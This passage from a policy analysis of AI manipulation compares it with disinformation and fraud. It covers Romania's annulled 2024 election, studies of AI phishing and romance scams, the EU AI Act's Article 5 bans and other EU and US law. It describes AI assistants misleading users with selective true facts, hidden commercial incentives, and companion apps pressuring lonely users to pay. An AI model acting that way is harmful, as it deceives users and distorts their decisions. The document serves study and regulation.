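Or she asks the AI assistant on her phone. The assistant's owner earns a commission from the property company. It replies that the bonds pay twice what her bank does, that the company has never missed a payment, and that thousands of pensioners own them. All of this is true, but the assistant leaves out the five years and the lack of compensation. If she were choosing how to vote, she might come across a false story that a candidate will abolish free bus travel, a fake campaign that steals her donation, or an assistant that mentions only the candidate's real failures.

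| | Disinformation | Fraud | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Someone spreads a false or misleading item | Someone takes money by deceit | Someone or something distorts how people decide |
| Is falsehood needed? | Usually, about the content or its source | Yes | No |
| Unit of harm | The item and its spread | The victim and the payment | A pattern across many conversations, or one high-stakes decision |
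| Who can see it | Anyone who comes across the item | The victim, and sometimes the bank | Each user sees one conversation; the provider may see them all |
| What the victim loses | An accurate picture of the facts | Money | A fair chance to judge, and sometimes money as well |
| Does the victim find out? | Sometimes, if a correction arrives | Usually, when the money is gone | Rarely |
| What evidence remains | Posts, accounts, advertising records | Messages and payments | Chat logs, instructions and training records, mostly in company hands |
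| Which remedy fits | Correction, labels, removal | Blocking and tracing payments, prosecution | Comparing answers with and without the suspected goal, and disclosing the goal |

Manipulation can be harder for its victims to discover than fraud or disinformation. The scam victim finds out when the scammer stops replying. Anyone can show that the government guarantee in the story doesn't exist, although the correction may not reach everyone who read it. But if the nurse follows the assistant's advice and the company survives, she collects £1,600 a year and recommends the assistant to her friends. She has suffered only process harm, because the assistant withheld what she needed to judge the risk. If the company fails, she loses as much as the scam victim, but she will probably blame the company rather than the assistant.

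Researchers can tell study participants what happened to them, but the nurse gets no such explanation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants discussed a fictional everyday problem with an AI assistant, then learned of its hidden incentive and rated how wrong it was.

Her conversation alone falls outside the EU's Code of Practice, but half a million like it might be covered. Someone who saw only one of them would find an incomplete answer, which is also common in honest advice.

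### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is a well-documented case of alleged covert campaigning, although AI's part in it remains unclear. Three weeks before the vote, a poll gave the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu about 1%. He won the first round on 24 November with 22.9%. *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024?*, Observator News' Romanian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, cites a French government report that a hashtag of his name drew 73.2 million TikTok views in seven days. About nine million Romanians use TikTok. *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* describes declassified intelligence that 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting him became highly active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been mostly dormant.

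On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round. The court said Georgescu had engaged in manipulation through "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence", as quoted in OSW's *Romania* (2024). It also objected to the funding of his campaign, for which he had declared no spending.

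In a September 2025 report, prosecutors alleged a Russian-linked operation with more than 2,000 Facebook pages, copies of trusted news sites and AI-generated content, according to Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election*. But neither the ruling nor that report shows how the interference changed people's votes, or how much of any change came from AI. Dormant accounts, coordinated posting and paid promotion don't require a language model. Many voters also had their own reasons to reject the established parties, and the runner-up, Elena Lasconi, had campaigned against political corruption too.

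Even the legal basis for annulling Romania's 2024 presidential election is still disputed. Green European Journal says the court relied on intelligence about foreign interference. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, said in November 2026 that Russian influence was not the legal reason. *Nicușor Dan despre alegerile prezidențiale din 2024* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that Dan listed three grounds: the zero declared spending, campaign material without the required financial code, and opaque use of social networks. He conceded that the court had only strong indications of the opaque social network use at the time, but said a TikTok report of 27,000 coordinated accounts had since confirmed it. Fakti.bg's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence* notes that Dan's own report on Russian interference, which he first expected to release by January 2026, had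 still not appeared.

Dan's three grounds concern the alleged hiding of who was paying and the exaggeration of support, not false statements about a policy or a rival, so this case is closer to manipulation than the word "disinformation" suggests. Unlike the nurse's conversation, it happened largely in public, so investigators could count accounts, check their creation dates, and compare a huge campaign with a declared budget of zero.

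The remedy still had serious drawbacks. In a poll shortly after the annulment, 62% of respondents called it a bad decision, and by January 2026 Georgescu was the country's most trusted politician in another poll, at 36%. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, has said that courts should annul a result only when irregularities demonstrably affected it. Such an effect is very hard to show for online campaigning, and would be even harder to show for private conversations.

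### AI in phishing and romance scams

The evidence is clearer for fraud because researchers can test it with harmless links and requests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link. The volunteers expected targeted marketing, and the links led to a survey.

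| Type of email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the study is too small to show that AI and experts are equally good. Both were clearly better than the ordinary email. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored its emails to each person. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a larger study, of 9,000 people at a university, likewise found AI-written emails as effective as those of communications professionals.

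AI mainly changes the cost of phishing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it could make phishing aimed at large audiences up to 50 times more profitable. They calculated this figure rather than observing real criminals, and people who click on a phishing link don't necessarily lose money.

Over several weeks, a romance-baiting scammer builds a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested the trust-building stage with 22 people, who each texted two partners for a week. Participants believed that both were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

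The sample is tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they were probably less skilled than real scammers. The participants also trusted the AI significantly more, and one described it as a very good listener.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the messaging that comes before anyone asks for money. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam, and forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

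In a romance scam, the manipulation begins long before the theft. For weeks the scammer uses affection to lower the victim's guard, and much of what he writes, such as a question about her day, isn't false. If she becomes suspicious just before the payment, she keeps her money, but he has still spent weeks exploiting her loneliness. AI reduces the cost of this prolonged manipulation, as it reduces the cost of writing false news stories. Although the final EU Code no longer mentions large-scale fraud, its wording could still cover a model that helped run such scams on a large population.

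### How true statements can mislead

To find out whether the nurse's assistant was slanting its answers, someone would have to ask it the same question with and without the commission. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) made this kind of comparison in *JANUS* with eight models, testing four of them in two modes. They wrote 160 scenarios about decisions such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarised the six facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, and was never instructed to mislead anyone.

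The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% when they had a goal, but with a goal they changed the order and wording. Giannouris and colleagues paired every favourable fact with every unfavourable one and found that models with a goal put the favourable fact first in roughly one more pair in ten. On a scale from −1 (worded against the goal) to 1 (in its favour), the average rose by 0.20. Writing "just $8,900" instead of "$8,900" would count as such a change. Finance was among the subjects with the most distortion, while law had almost none.

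An assistant that conceals the five-year term may therefore be less typical than one that mentions it last and calls it "a medium-term commitment". But these models summarised a short list of facts, so any omission would have been conspicuous. An assistant that chooses from everything it knows about a company can leave out far more. The main scores also measure the summaries, not what readers decided after reading them.

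The closest evidence on how this affects people comes from Costello and colleagues, who had an AI argue for conspiracy theories. In one experiment, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 11.9 points in an earlier experiment without that rule. Since 91% of the theories were rated false in fact-checking, the AI had mostly moved people towards false conclusions using claims that were mostly true. Psychologists call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression.

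The test is imperfect because about 6% of the model's claims were still false. Part of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory. When it did argue as instructed, its effect was 64% as large as before. A manipulator who sticks to the truth is therefore less persuasive but still has considerable influence. The disadvantage may be smaller for ordinary decisions, because far more true facts support buying a risky bond or choosing a mediocre candidate than support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

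### The objection that this is only propaganda and advertising

A sceptic could argue that "harmful manipulation" is a new name for an old practice. Advertisers have always put the good news first, and propagandists have always known that selected true facts work better than a lie that can be exposed. The research that Giannouris and colleagues build on supports this, since psychologists were measuring the effects of framing in 1981 and published a study of paltering between people in 2017. Laws on advertising, elections and fraud already exist. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises the Code's language on democratic processes as too abstract and asks for concrete threats, such as vote suppression, instead. The sceptic could conclude that a list of concrete threats would make the general category unnecessary.

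The usual reply is that an assistant differs from a poster because it responds to its user, does so in private, and has the user's trust. The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others.

Interactivity is the best-supported difference, since conversations with an AI changed more minds than short written messages did. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also reports that an AI did more than paid human persuaders to lead quiz-takers to both right and wrong answers. But door-to-door salesmen also interact with their customers, and AI lost its lead over champion debaters when researchers restricted it to human speed and length. AI mostly changes the quantity of persuasion, because a company can now nearly afford the equivalent of a skilled salesman for every customer at every hour, which it never could before.

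The evidence on whether trust in AI makes people easier to manipulate is mixed. In one of Costello's experiments, people's trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it had misled them, compared with 0.37 points after it had argued against the conspiracy theory. They rated it about equally unbiased in both cases. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users were harder to persuade. Kalla's eight-week experiment found that an assistant arguing in passing had almost no effect. Nobody has yet shown that months of trust in an assistant make people easier to manipulate.

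Privacy makes manipulation by an AI assistant harder to detect and rebut. When a party puts up a misleading poster, its rivals can answer it and journalists can photograph it, but they don't see what an assistant tells someone in private. Princeton's researchers had to ask questions through 160 volunteers' own accounts to find a slight slant in ChatGPT's political answers. Salespeople and canvassers also talk to people in private, but thousands of them can't all change their pitch overnight without anyone noticing. No experiment described here tests whether privacy also makes an argument more persuasive.

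AI manipulation uses familiar techniques, and the experiments don't suggest that it exploits a new weakness in human reasoning. But even if an AI assistant were no more persuasive than a leaflet, the existing rules would not be enough, because many of them depend on someone other than the target being able to see the message.

### What fact-checking, takedown and payment tracing miss

Fact-checkers look for false claims, and the nurse's assistant made none. A more careful checker could also look for missing important facts, but nearly all the summaries in the JANUS experiment would pass that test too. Corrections reversed the false beliefs in Costello's experiments, but the researchers knew exactly what the AI had told each person and could reply immediately, which a newspaper can't do for half a million private conversations.

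Takedown requires a specific item to remove, such as a TikTok post or account. The European Commission could also order TikTok to preserve its data on the Romanian election. Even in that case, officials had trouble finding a proportionate remedy, and Romania's audiovisual regulator briefly considered blocking TikTok nationwide, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*. An AI assistant writes a new answer each time, so deleting one answer does not affect the next, and switching off the assistant would also remove its good advice.

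Labels have a similar gap. The EU's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic (DLA Piper, 2026), so it does not cover a slanted text answer from a chatbot that everyone knows to be a chatbot. Labels can also do harm. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a finding by the US standards agency NIST that people distrust authentic content more when its record of origin is incomplete than when it has none.

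Payment tracing begins when a victim reports a loss or a bank notices an odd transfer. It often fails even against ordinary fraud. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that accounts linked to scams laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency in four years, and that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. The nurse consents to pay £20,000 to a real company and receives the product, so her bank has no reason to stop the payment. A vote involves no payment. Investigators could still trace the commission from the property company to the assistant's owner, much as Romanian officials compared Georgescu's campaign with his accounts. But there would be no commission to trace if the slant came from training and nobody had paid for it.

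Content filters also have difficulty detecting manipulation when no single message is harmful. In Heiding's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails. In Gressel's study, three popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because each message looked like ordinary friendliness. The studies tested different tools, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a patient manipulator doesn't have to make the request in a single message, as a phishing email does.

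Telling people about a chatbot's motive may work better than checking its content. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that a chatbot may have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. A more specific version added that the AI had instructions to make the reader agree or disagree with a particular statement. Any chatbot could show the general warning. The specific one would have helped the nurse more, but only someone who knew about the commission could have written it.

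## Which fundamental rights are at stake and where the law draws the line

Fundamental rights mainly bind states. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. The retired nurse therefore can't simply sue the assistant's owner for breaching her freedom of thought, even if the assistant withheld information she needed to judge the bonds.

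These rights reach private companies indirectly. Legislators can write them into laws that companies must obey, as the EU did in the AI Act, and courts must then interpret those laws in the light of the Charter. States also have a duty to protect people's rights from violation by others, so a government that ignored serious manipulation by companies might itself breach that duty. It is unclear how far the duty goes for freedom of thought. *Freedom of thought*, by Ahmed Shaheed (2021), then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, relays the argument that states must create conditions in which people can think freely, as well as a warning that governments could use such a duty to justify propaganda and control of the media.

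### Why freedom of thought is absolute

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, freedom of thought is absolute. A state may never interfere with what people think, even in an emergency, though it may restrict what they say or do if the restriction is set out in law and necessary, for instance to protect public safety or other people's rights. René Cassin, who helped to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights". A thought that stays in someone's head can't hurt anybody else, so the usual reasons for a restriction don't apply.

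Because freedom of thought is protected absolutely, defining violations of it broadly is risky. If every advert that changed someone's mind breached this freedom, no public interest could justify such adverts, and states would have to stop them. The Covenant's drafters avoided this result by agreeing that the ban on coercion did not apply to "moral or intellectual persuasion".

The law is unsettled on influence that is neither a good argument nor a threat. Shaheed describes three ways of altering thoughts that might breach the right to freedom of thought. Coercion includes threats of violence or of losing access to education or work. Modification changes the brain directly, for example by giving someone drugs without consent. Manipulation takes control of a person's psychology by working through it, and is the closest of the three to what a chatbot could do. A growing number of legal scholars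 think the right covers manipulation, but by 2021 the UN's Human Rights Committee had considered freedom of thought in at most one case, and the European Court of Human Rights had tended to avoid the question.

Shaheed suggests asking whether the person freely agreed to the influence, whether a reasonable person would have noticed it, whether the influencer exploited an imbalance of power, and whether the influence caused harm. The nurse asked for advice, but she didn't know about the commission and could hardly have detected it from the answer. Commentators disagree about whether she would also have to show harm. Some treat harm only as an aggravating factor. On their view, which gives legal weight to process harm, influence could breach her freedom of thought even if it led her to a good investment.

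### From manipulation to the other rights

The EU's ban on manipulation most directly protects human *dignity*, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). Someone who manipulates people treats them as "mere tools for achieving certain ends" and ignores their ability to choose for themselves. The Charter also protects *mental integrity*. Some scholars read this as a right against significant interference with the mind without consent, though Shaheed found that the relevant courts had not yet ruled on the point. A companion app that damages a user's mental health would more plausibly violate this right than an assistant that slightly changes a user's opinion of a tax.

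States can limit most of the remaining rights for a good reason if the limit is proportionate. Manipulation may affect the *freedom to receive information* when it hides facts that a person needs. But this freedom mainly stops governments from blocking information and doesn't entitle anyone to a balanced answer from a company. It also protects people who want to use chatbots, since a government that forbade chatbots to discuss elections would be restricting what voters can read.

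*Privacy and data protection* can suffer before any attempt at influence if a manipulator first builds a profile of the person. Shaheed cites allegations that lending apps in Kenya searched users' phone data to predict when they would be most vulnerable to predatory credit offers. A system that picks its targets or tactics by ethnic origin, religion, disability or age may also breach the right to *non-discrimination*. Even a system that doesn't record those traits can breach it. For example, an advertiser who aims predatory loans at certain postcodes may reach mostly one ethnic group.

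*Children* have a right to have adults treat their best interests as a primary consideration. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate children or interfere with their freedom of thought, so there is more agreement about children than adults. Shaheed also relays reports that Facebook had claimed to be able to identify when children felt "insecure" or "worthless". *Consumer protection* appears in the Charter as an aim of EU policy, but enforceable rights come from ordinary consumer law. Manipulation undermines consumer protection by getting people to buy what they would otherwise have refused.

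The *right to vote freely* addresses manipulation most directly. In its 1996 guidance on the Covenant, the Human Rights Committee wrote that voters should form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". The European Court of Human Rights has indicated that an intention to vote for a particular party can count as a thought, so manipulating voters may affect both their right to vote and their freedom of thought, which is absolute. Spain's Constitutional Court has gone further than most, ruling that political microtargeting (using personal data to tailor what individual voters see) threatened "ideological freedom".

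### What the AI Act's two bans require

Article 5(1) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques (point (a)) or exploit certain vulnerabilities (point (b)). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reprints the wording. Both bans apply to companies that sell AI systems and to those that use them. An authority has to establish every element of a ban and a plausible causal link between them. The Commission explains how it interprets each element in its guidelines, but these are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

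Point (a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, none of which the Act defines. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include flashed images, masked sounds and misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. They count even if the person notices them but can't resist, so an AI companion's attempt to make a user feel guilty could qualify. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

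The Commission argues that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because human raters reward them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses that the ban doesn't depend on intent. On this view, the models that learned from simulated users to encourage drug-taking could fall under it. The word "purposefully" suggests, however, that a human must have intended the manipulation, and one legal reading of the Act takes that position. The Commission also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It is not obvious how to distinguish incidental manipulation from learned manipulation, so much may depend on what the provider did to prevent it.

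**The exploited vulnerability.** Point (b) applies only if the system exploits a vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. Such situations include extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and the Commission thinks temporary problems such as unemployment or serious debt may also count. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it, but a company that exploits it may still breach point (a). Of the four troubles that customers disclosed in the study by Jiang and colleagues, only a shortage of money comes close to a vulnerability that point (b) covers.

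**Material distortion of behaviour.** Both bans apply only to AI systems that aim to change people's behaviour substantially or have that effect. Authorities don't have to prove that anyone behaved differently, because a likely effect is enough. The European Commission borrowed this approach from consumer law. Authorities normally assess the effect on the average member of the targeted group, but they may consider a specific person when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters because a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people.

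**An impaired decision.** Point (a) also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make one they would not otherwise have made. The Commission cites a Court of Justice ruling under consumer law that even correct information may mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The nurse's assistant could therefore meet this test even though it told her nothing false. Point (b) has no separate test of this kind, because the law assumes that the people it protects already find it harder to resist.

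The changed behaviour must cause **significant harm** or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission would consider how severe it is, how it builds up, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. Harm from a chatbot that encouraged suicide would count, but a bruise normally would not. The nurse could lose her £20,000, but an authority would still have to show that such a loss was reasonably likely, given that the assistant recommended a legal product from a company that might well survive.

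This last test means that the bans don't cover process harm alone. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. On the stricter view of freedom of thought that Shaheed reports, these techniques might still wrong the chatbot's users, because a good result doesn't excuse the method. Article 5 therefore protects an absolute right only when its breach is likely to cause serious damage.

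### A companion that sells and an assistant that leans

Suppose a companion app charges for messages. Whenever a lonely man's credit runs low, his AI companion tells him that she will spend the night alone and frightened unless he buys more credit. In six months he spends €4,000, falls behind with his rent and stops seeing his friends.

Suppose a popular assistant usually mentions one party's achievements before its failures, and does the reverse for the rival party. Everything it says is true. Most users don't notice the order, and a small number of them vote differently because of it.

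| Test | Companion app | Political assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Technique under point (a) | Probably manipulative, even if he sees through it | Possibly, if the owner ordered the slant; probably not, if it is an accident of training |
| Vulnerability under point (b) | Loneliness doesn't count, but disability or being under 18 could | None in most cases |
| Material distortion | Likely, if he would not have bought the messages without the pressure | Probably too slight |
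| Impaired decision | Likely, because fear and guilt replace a judgement about value | Uncertain, since voters can consult other sources |
| Significant harm | Likely, because of the debt and isolation | Very hard to show for any one voter |
| Probable result | Banned under point (a) | Allowed |

Whether the companion app's messages are legal under Article 5 depends heavily on how much harm they cause. If the man had spent €10 and forgotten about it, the same messages would probably be legal. The European Commission similarly distinguishes between two companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour. The other has a human-like design that keeps people engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A regulator would find it harder to tell these apps apart in practice, because psychological harm can build up slowly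 and is difficult to measure. The goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues shows influence but not significant harm.

The political assistant fails more than one test. The Commission excludes minor influence, and Kalla's stealth chatbot hardly changed opinions. Even if the effect were larger, it would be unclear what the voter had lost. Her health and savings are unchanged, and she may be happy with her vote. The Commission accepts that harm to individuals can combine with wider harm to society, but it doesn't clearly treat harm to society as enough on its own.

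### Small harms to very many people

If an AI shopping assistant manipulates 10 million people into wasting €2 each, they lose €20 million in total, but no individual suffers significant harm. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but that the individual effects must be "always material and significant in each case". On that reading, many trivial harms don't add up to a significant one, although a large number of victims can make a serious harm worse. A court might take a broader view, since the Commission also tells authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects.

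The gap is larger in politics, because Article 5 offers no clear way to add up the votes that a slightly slanted assistant might change across an electorate.

There is still a good argument for the threshold. Without it, authorities could treat ordinary advertising, or any answer with a debatable emphasis, as a forbidden practice. A breach can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe. But if Article 5 covers only serious harm to individuals, other rules have to deal with small harms to many people. The EU's Code of Practice treats these as a model-level risk that developers must assess.

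### What other EU laws add

*Consumer law* covers much of the commercial side of the gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision she would not otherwise have taken. It doesn't require significant harm, so it could apply to the €2 purchases and to a milder version of the companion app. The European Commission points to a 2024 ruling in which the Court of Justice accepted that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. But the directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it doesn't protect people as voters.

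*Data protection law* regulates the use of personal profiles to tailor messages. Companies must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Meta needed users' consent before using data about their activity outside its services to personalise adverts. A companion app that used notes about a man's loneliness to time its sales messages might therefore break the law before he bought anything. But these rules do little about slanted messages that are the same for everyone, because they don't use anybody's personal data.

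The *Digital Services Act* regulates online platforms and search engines. It bans *dark patterns*, interfaces that mislead or pressure users into choices they did not intend, and gives minors extra protection. The largest services must also assess and reduce systemic risks from their design, including their recommendation systems and advertising. This duty fits small effects on many people better than Article 5 of the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act covers an assistant that is part of a large search engine more clearly than a stand-alone chatbot or companion app, which may not count as a platform.

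The *political advertising regulation*, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires advertisers to disclose when and how they target people, including any use of AI. They may target people online only with their explicit consent and only using data collected from them. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions, or target people who are at least a year below voting age. A political party that paid a company to have its AI assistant recommend the party could fall under these rules. If an assistant's answer favoured a party but nobody had paid for this and no political actor had asked for it, the answer would be hard to classify as an advert.

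These laws would apply to the companion app in several ways, but mostly not to the political assistant if it is a separate product, treats all users alike and has no sponsor. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a company can use its compliance with data protection law and the Digital Services Act to help show that it also complies with Article 5.

### What applies in December 2026

The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities enforce them against most AI systems. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company makes the model and the product, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually handle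 one about a companion app built on another company's model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, but this is little help to people who don't know a system has manipulated them.

Regulators do not appear to have announced any decision or fine under either ban by early December 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned the safety, security and monitoring of advanced models, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. These requests are an early step in supervision and don't mean the companies have broken the law.

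Two further bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can breach the new bans if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its safeguards are inadequate. The new bans should be easier to enforce than the ban on manipulation, because authorities can test what a system produces and don't have to show that an image changed anyone's behaviour.

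The Act also lists AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which subjects them to strict duties but doesn't ban them. The EU has postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, the date The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives for all the listed high-risk uses. A system made to persuade voters by text message would then face extra checks, but this listing wouldn't cover a general assistant with an accidental slant, because it isn't *intended* to influence votes.

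Regulators have made more use of the older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million for failings including a lack of effective age checks. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about which accounts X had verified. Neither case established that an AI had manipulated anyone in conversation.

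### A treaty without a list of bans

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states that ratify it to respect dignity and individual autonomy, and to take measures that seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. This wording fits the political assistant better than Article 5 does, because it concerns opinions and doesn't require significant harm to an individual.

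But the convention leaves most practical decisions to governments. It doesn't list banned practices or set fines, and each state must consider for itself whether some uses of AI need a ban. A state can apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks they pose in another way. Someone manipulated by a chatbot would still depend on national law.

### The free-speech objection in the United States

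The United States relies mainly on older rules against unfair and deceptive business practices, together with newer state laws. The Federal Trade Commission could use the older rules against a companion app that deceived customers. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. The Texas law is narrower than Article 5, which doesn't require intent and can cover financial harm.

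Broader rules would face an objection under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Political speech has the strongest protection, and false statements don't automatically lose protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Tailoring a message may also be protected, since in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the court struck down limits on using doctors' prescription records to market drugs to them. Critics can also argue that "manipulation" is a vague term that officials could use to punish opinions they dislike. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content, largely on free-speech grounds.

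The objection is weaker for the companion app than for the political assistant, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims in the same way. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's words are speech when no person chose them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's claim that a Character.AI companion had contributed to her son's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. But users may have a right to receive a chatbot's output even if the chatbot has no right to speak.

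This objection applies in Europe as well as in the United States, because the EU Charter also protects free expression. European courts have more room to weigh that freedom against other rights, but the practical difficulty is the same. Before punishing a slanted political answer, an official would have to decide what an unslanted one looks like, and might have to do so a few weeks before an election in which the official's own government is seeking re-election.

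## How influence on citizens can damage democracy

Election campaigns exist to change voters' minds, so changing votes does not in itself damage democracy. A chatbot that told 100,000 people the true cost of a tax plan might swing a close election and leave voters better informed. A chatbot that misled 50,000 people on each side might not change the result but leave all of them less able to decide for themselves.

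Critics of AI persuasion argue that it threatens other things a democracy needs: citizens who form their own judgements, roughly equal chances to influence others, public argument in which opponents can reply, and political information that doesn't depend on a few gatekeepers.

### Citizens who judge for themselves

An election is supposed to show what the people want, which is hard if their wishes came from AI. ERR's *LSE uuring*, an Estonian report on an article in the journal *Perspectives on Politics*, describes an "autonomy paradox" in which AI can help people make their own political decisions by giving them information and comparing positions, but can also shape their preferences without their noticing. A co-author argues that if citizens can't tell their own reasoning from the system's influence, it becomes unclear what it means to represent the popular will.

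The argument is too broad if any unnoticed influence counts against a vote, because people have always absorbed opinions from parents, newspapers and trade unions without keeping track. It is more convincing if limited to influence that leaves people less able to examine their reasons, but the evidence on that is mixed. The political scientist Ethan Porter told Scientific American that the experiments on AI persuasion show that facts can change minds even when they contradict prior beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies also found this encouraging, but pointed out that apparent facts sway people whether or not they are true.

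NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot offered to compare candidates by criteria that he chose. On immigration, it set out the Republican senator's record but did not guess at her Democratic opponent's position, because the opponent had published less about it. Few voters have a friend who would give them this much help. But Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, warned that a chatbot may select material that fits a user's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

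*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, summarises a study of people in the UK who use AI for political information. In the underlying paper, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), participants who researched political topics with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who did their own internet searches. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports a test of such a guide on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used it reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. These results are good for democracy, but people who intend to vote do not always do so, and the guide's developers had built it to be fair.

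### Conspiracy theories, argued down and argued up

The best-known evidence that AI can improve public judgement is a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI substantially and lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Those theories were mostly old, so the model had plenty of evidence about them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested theories that were only days old. The researchers recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 people) or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Some participants discussed their theory with an AI that argued against it, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest talked to an AI about something else.

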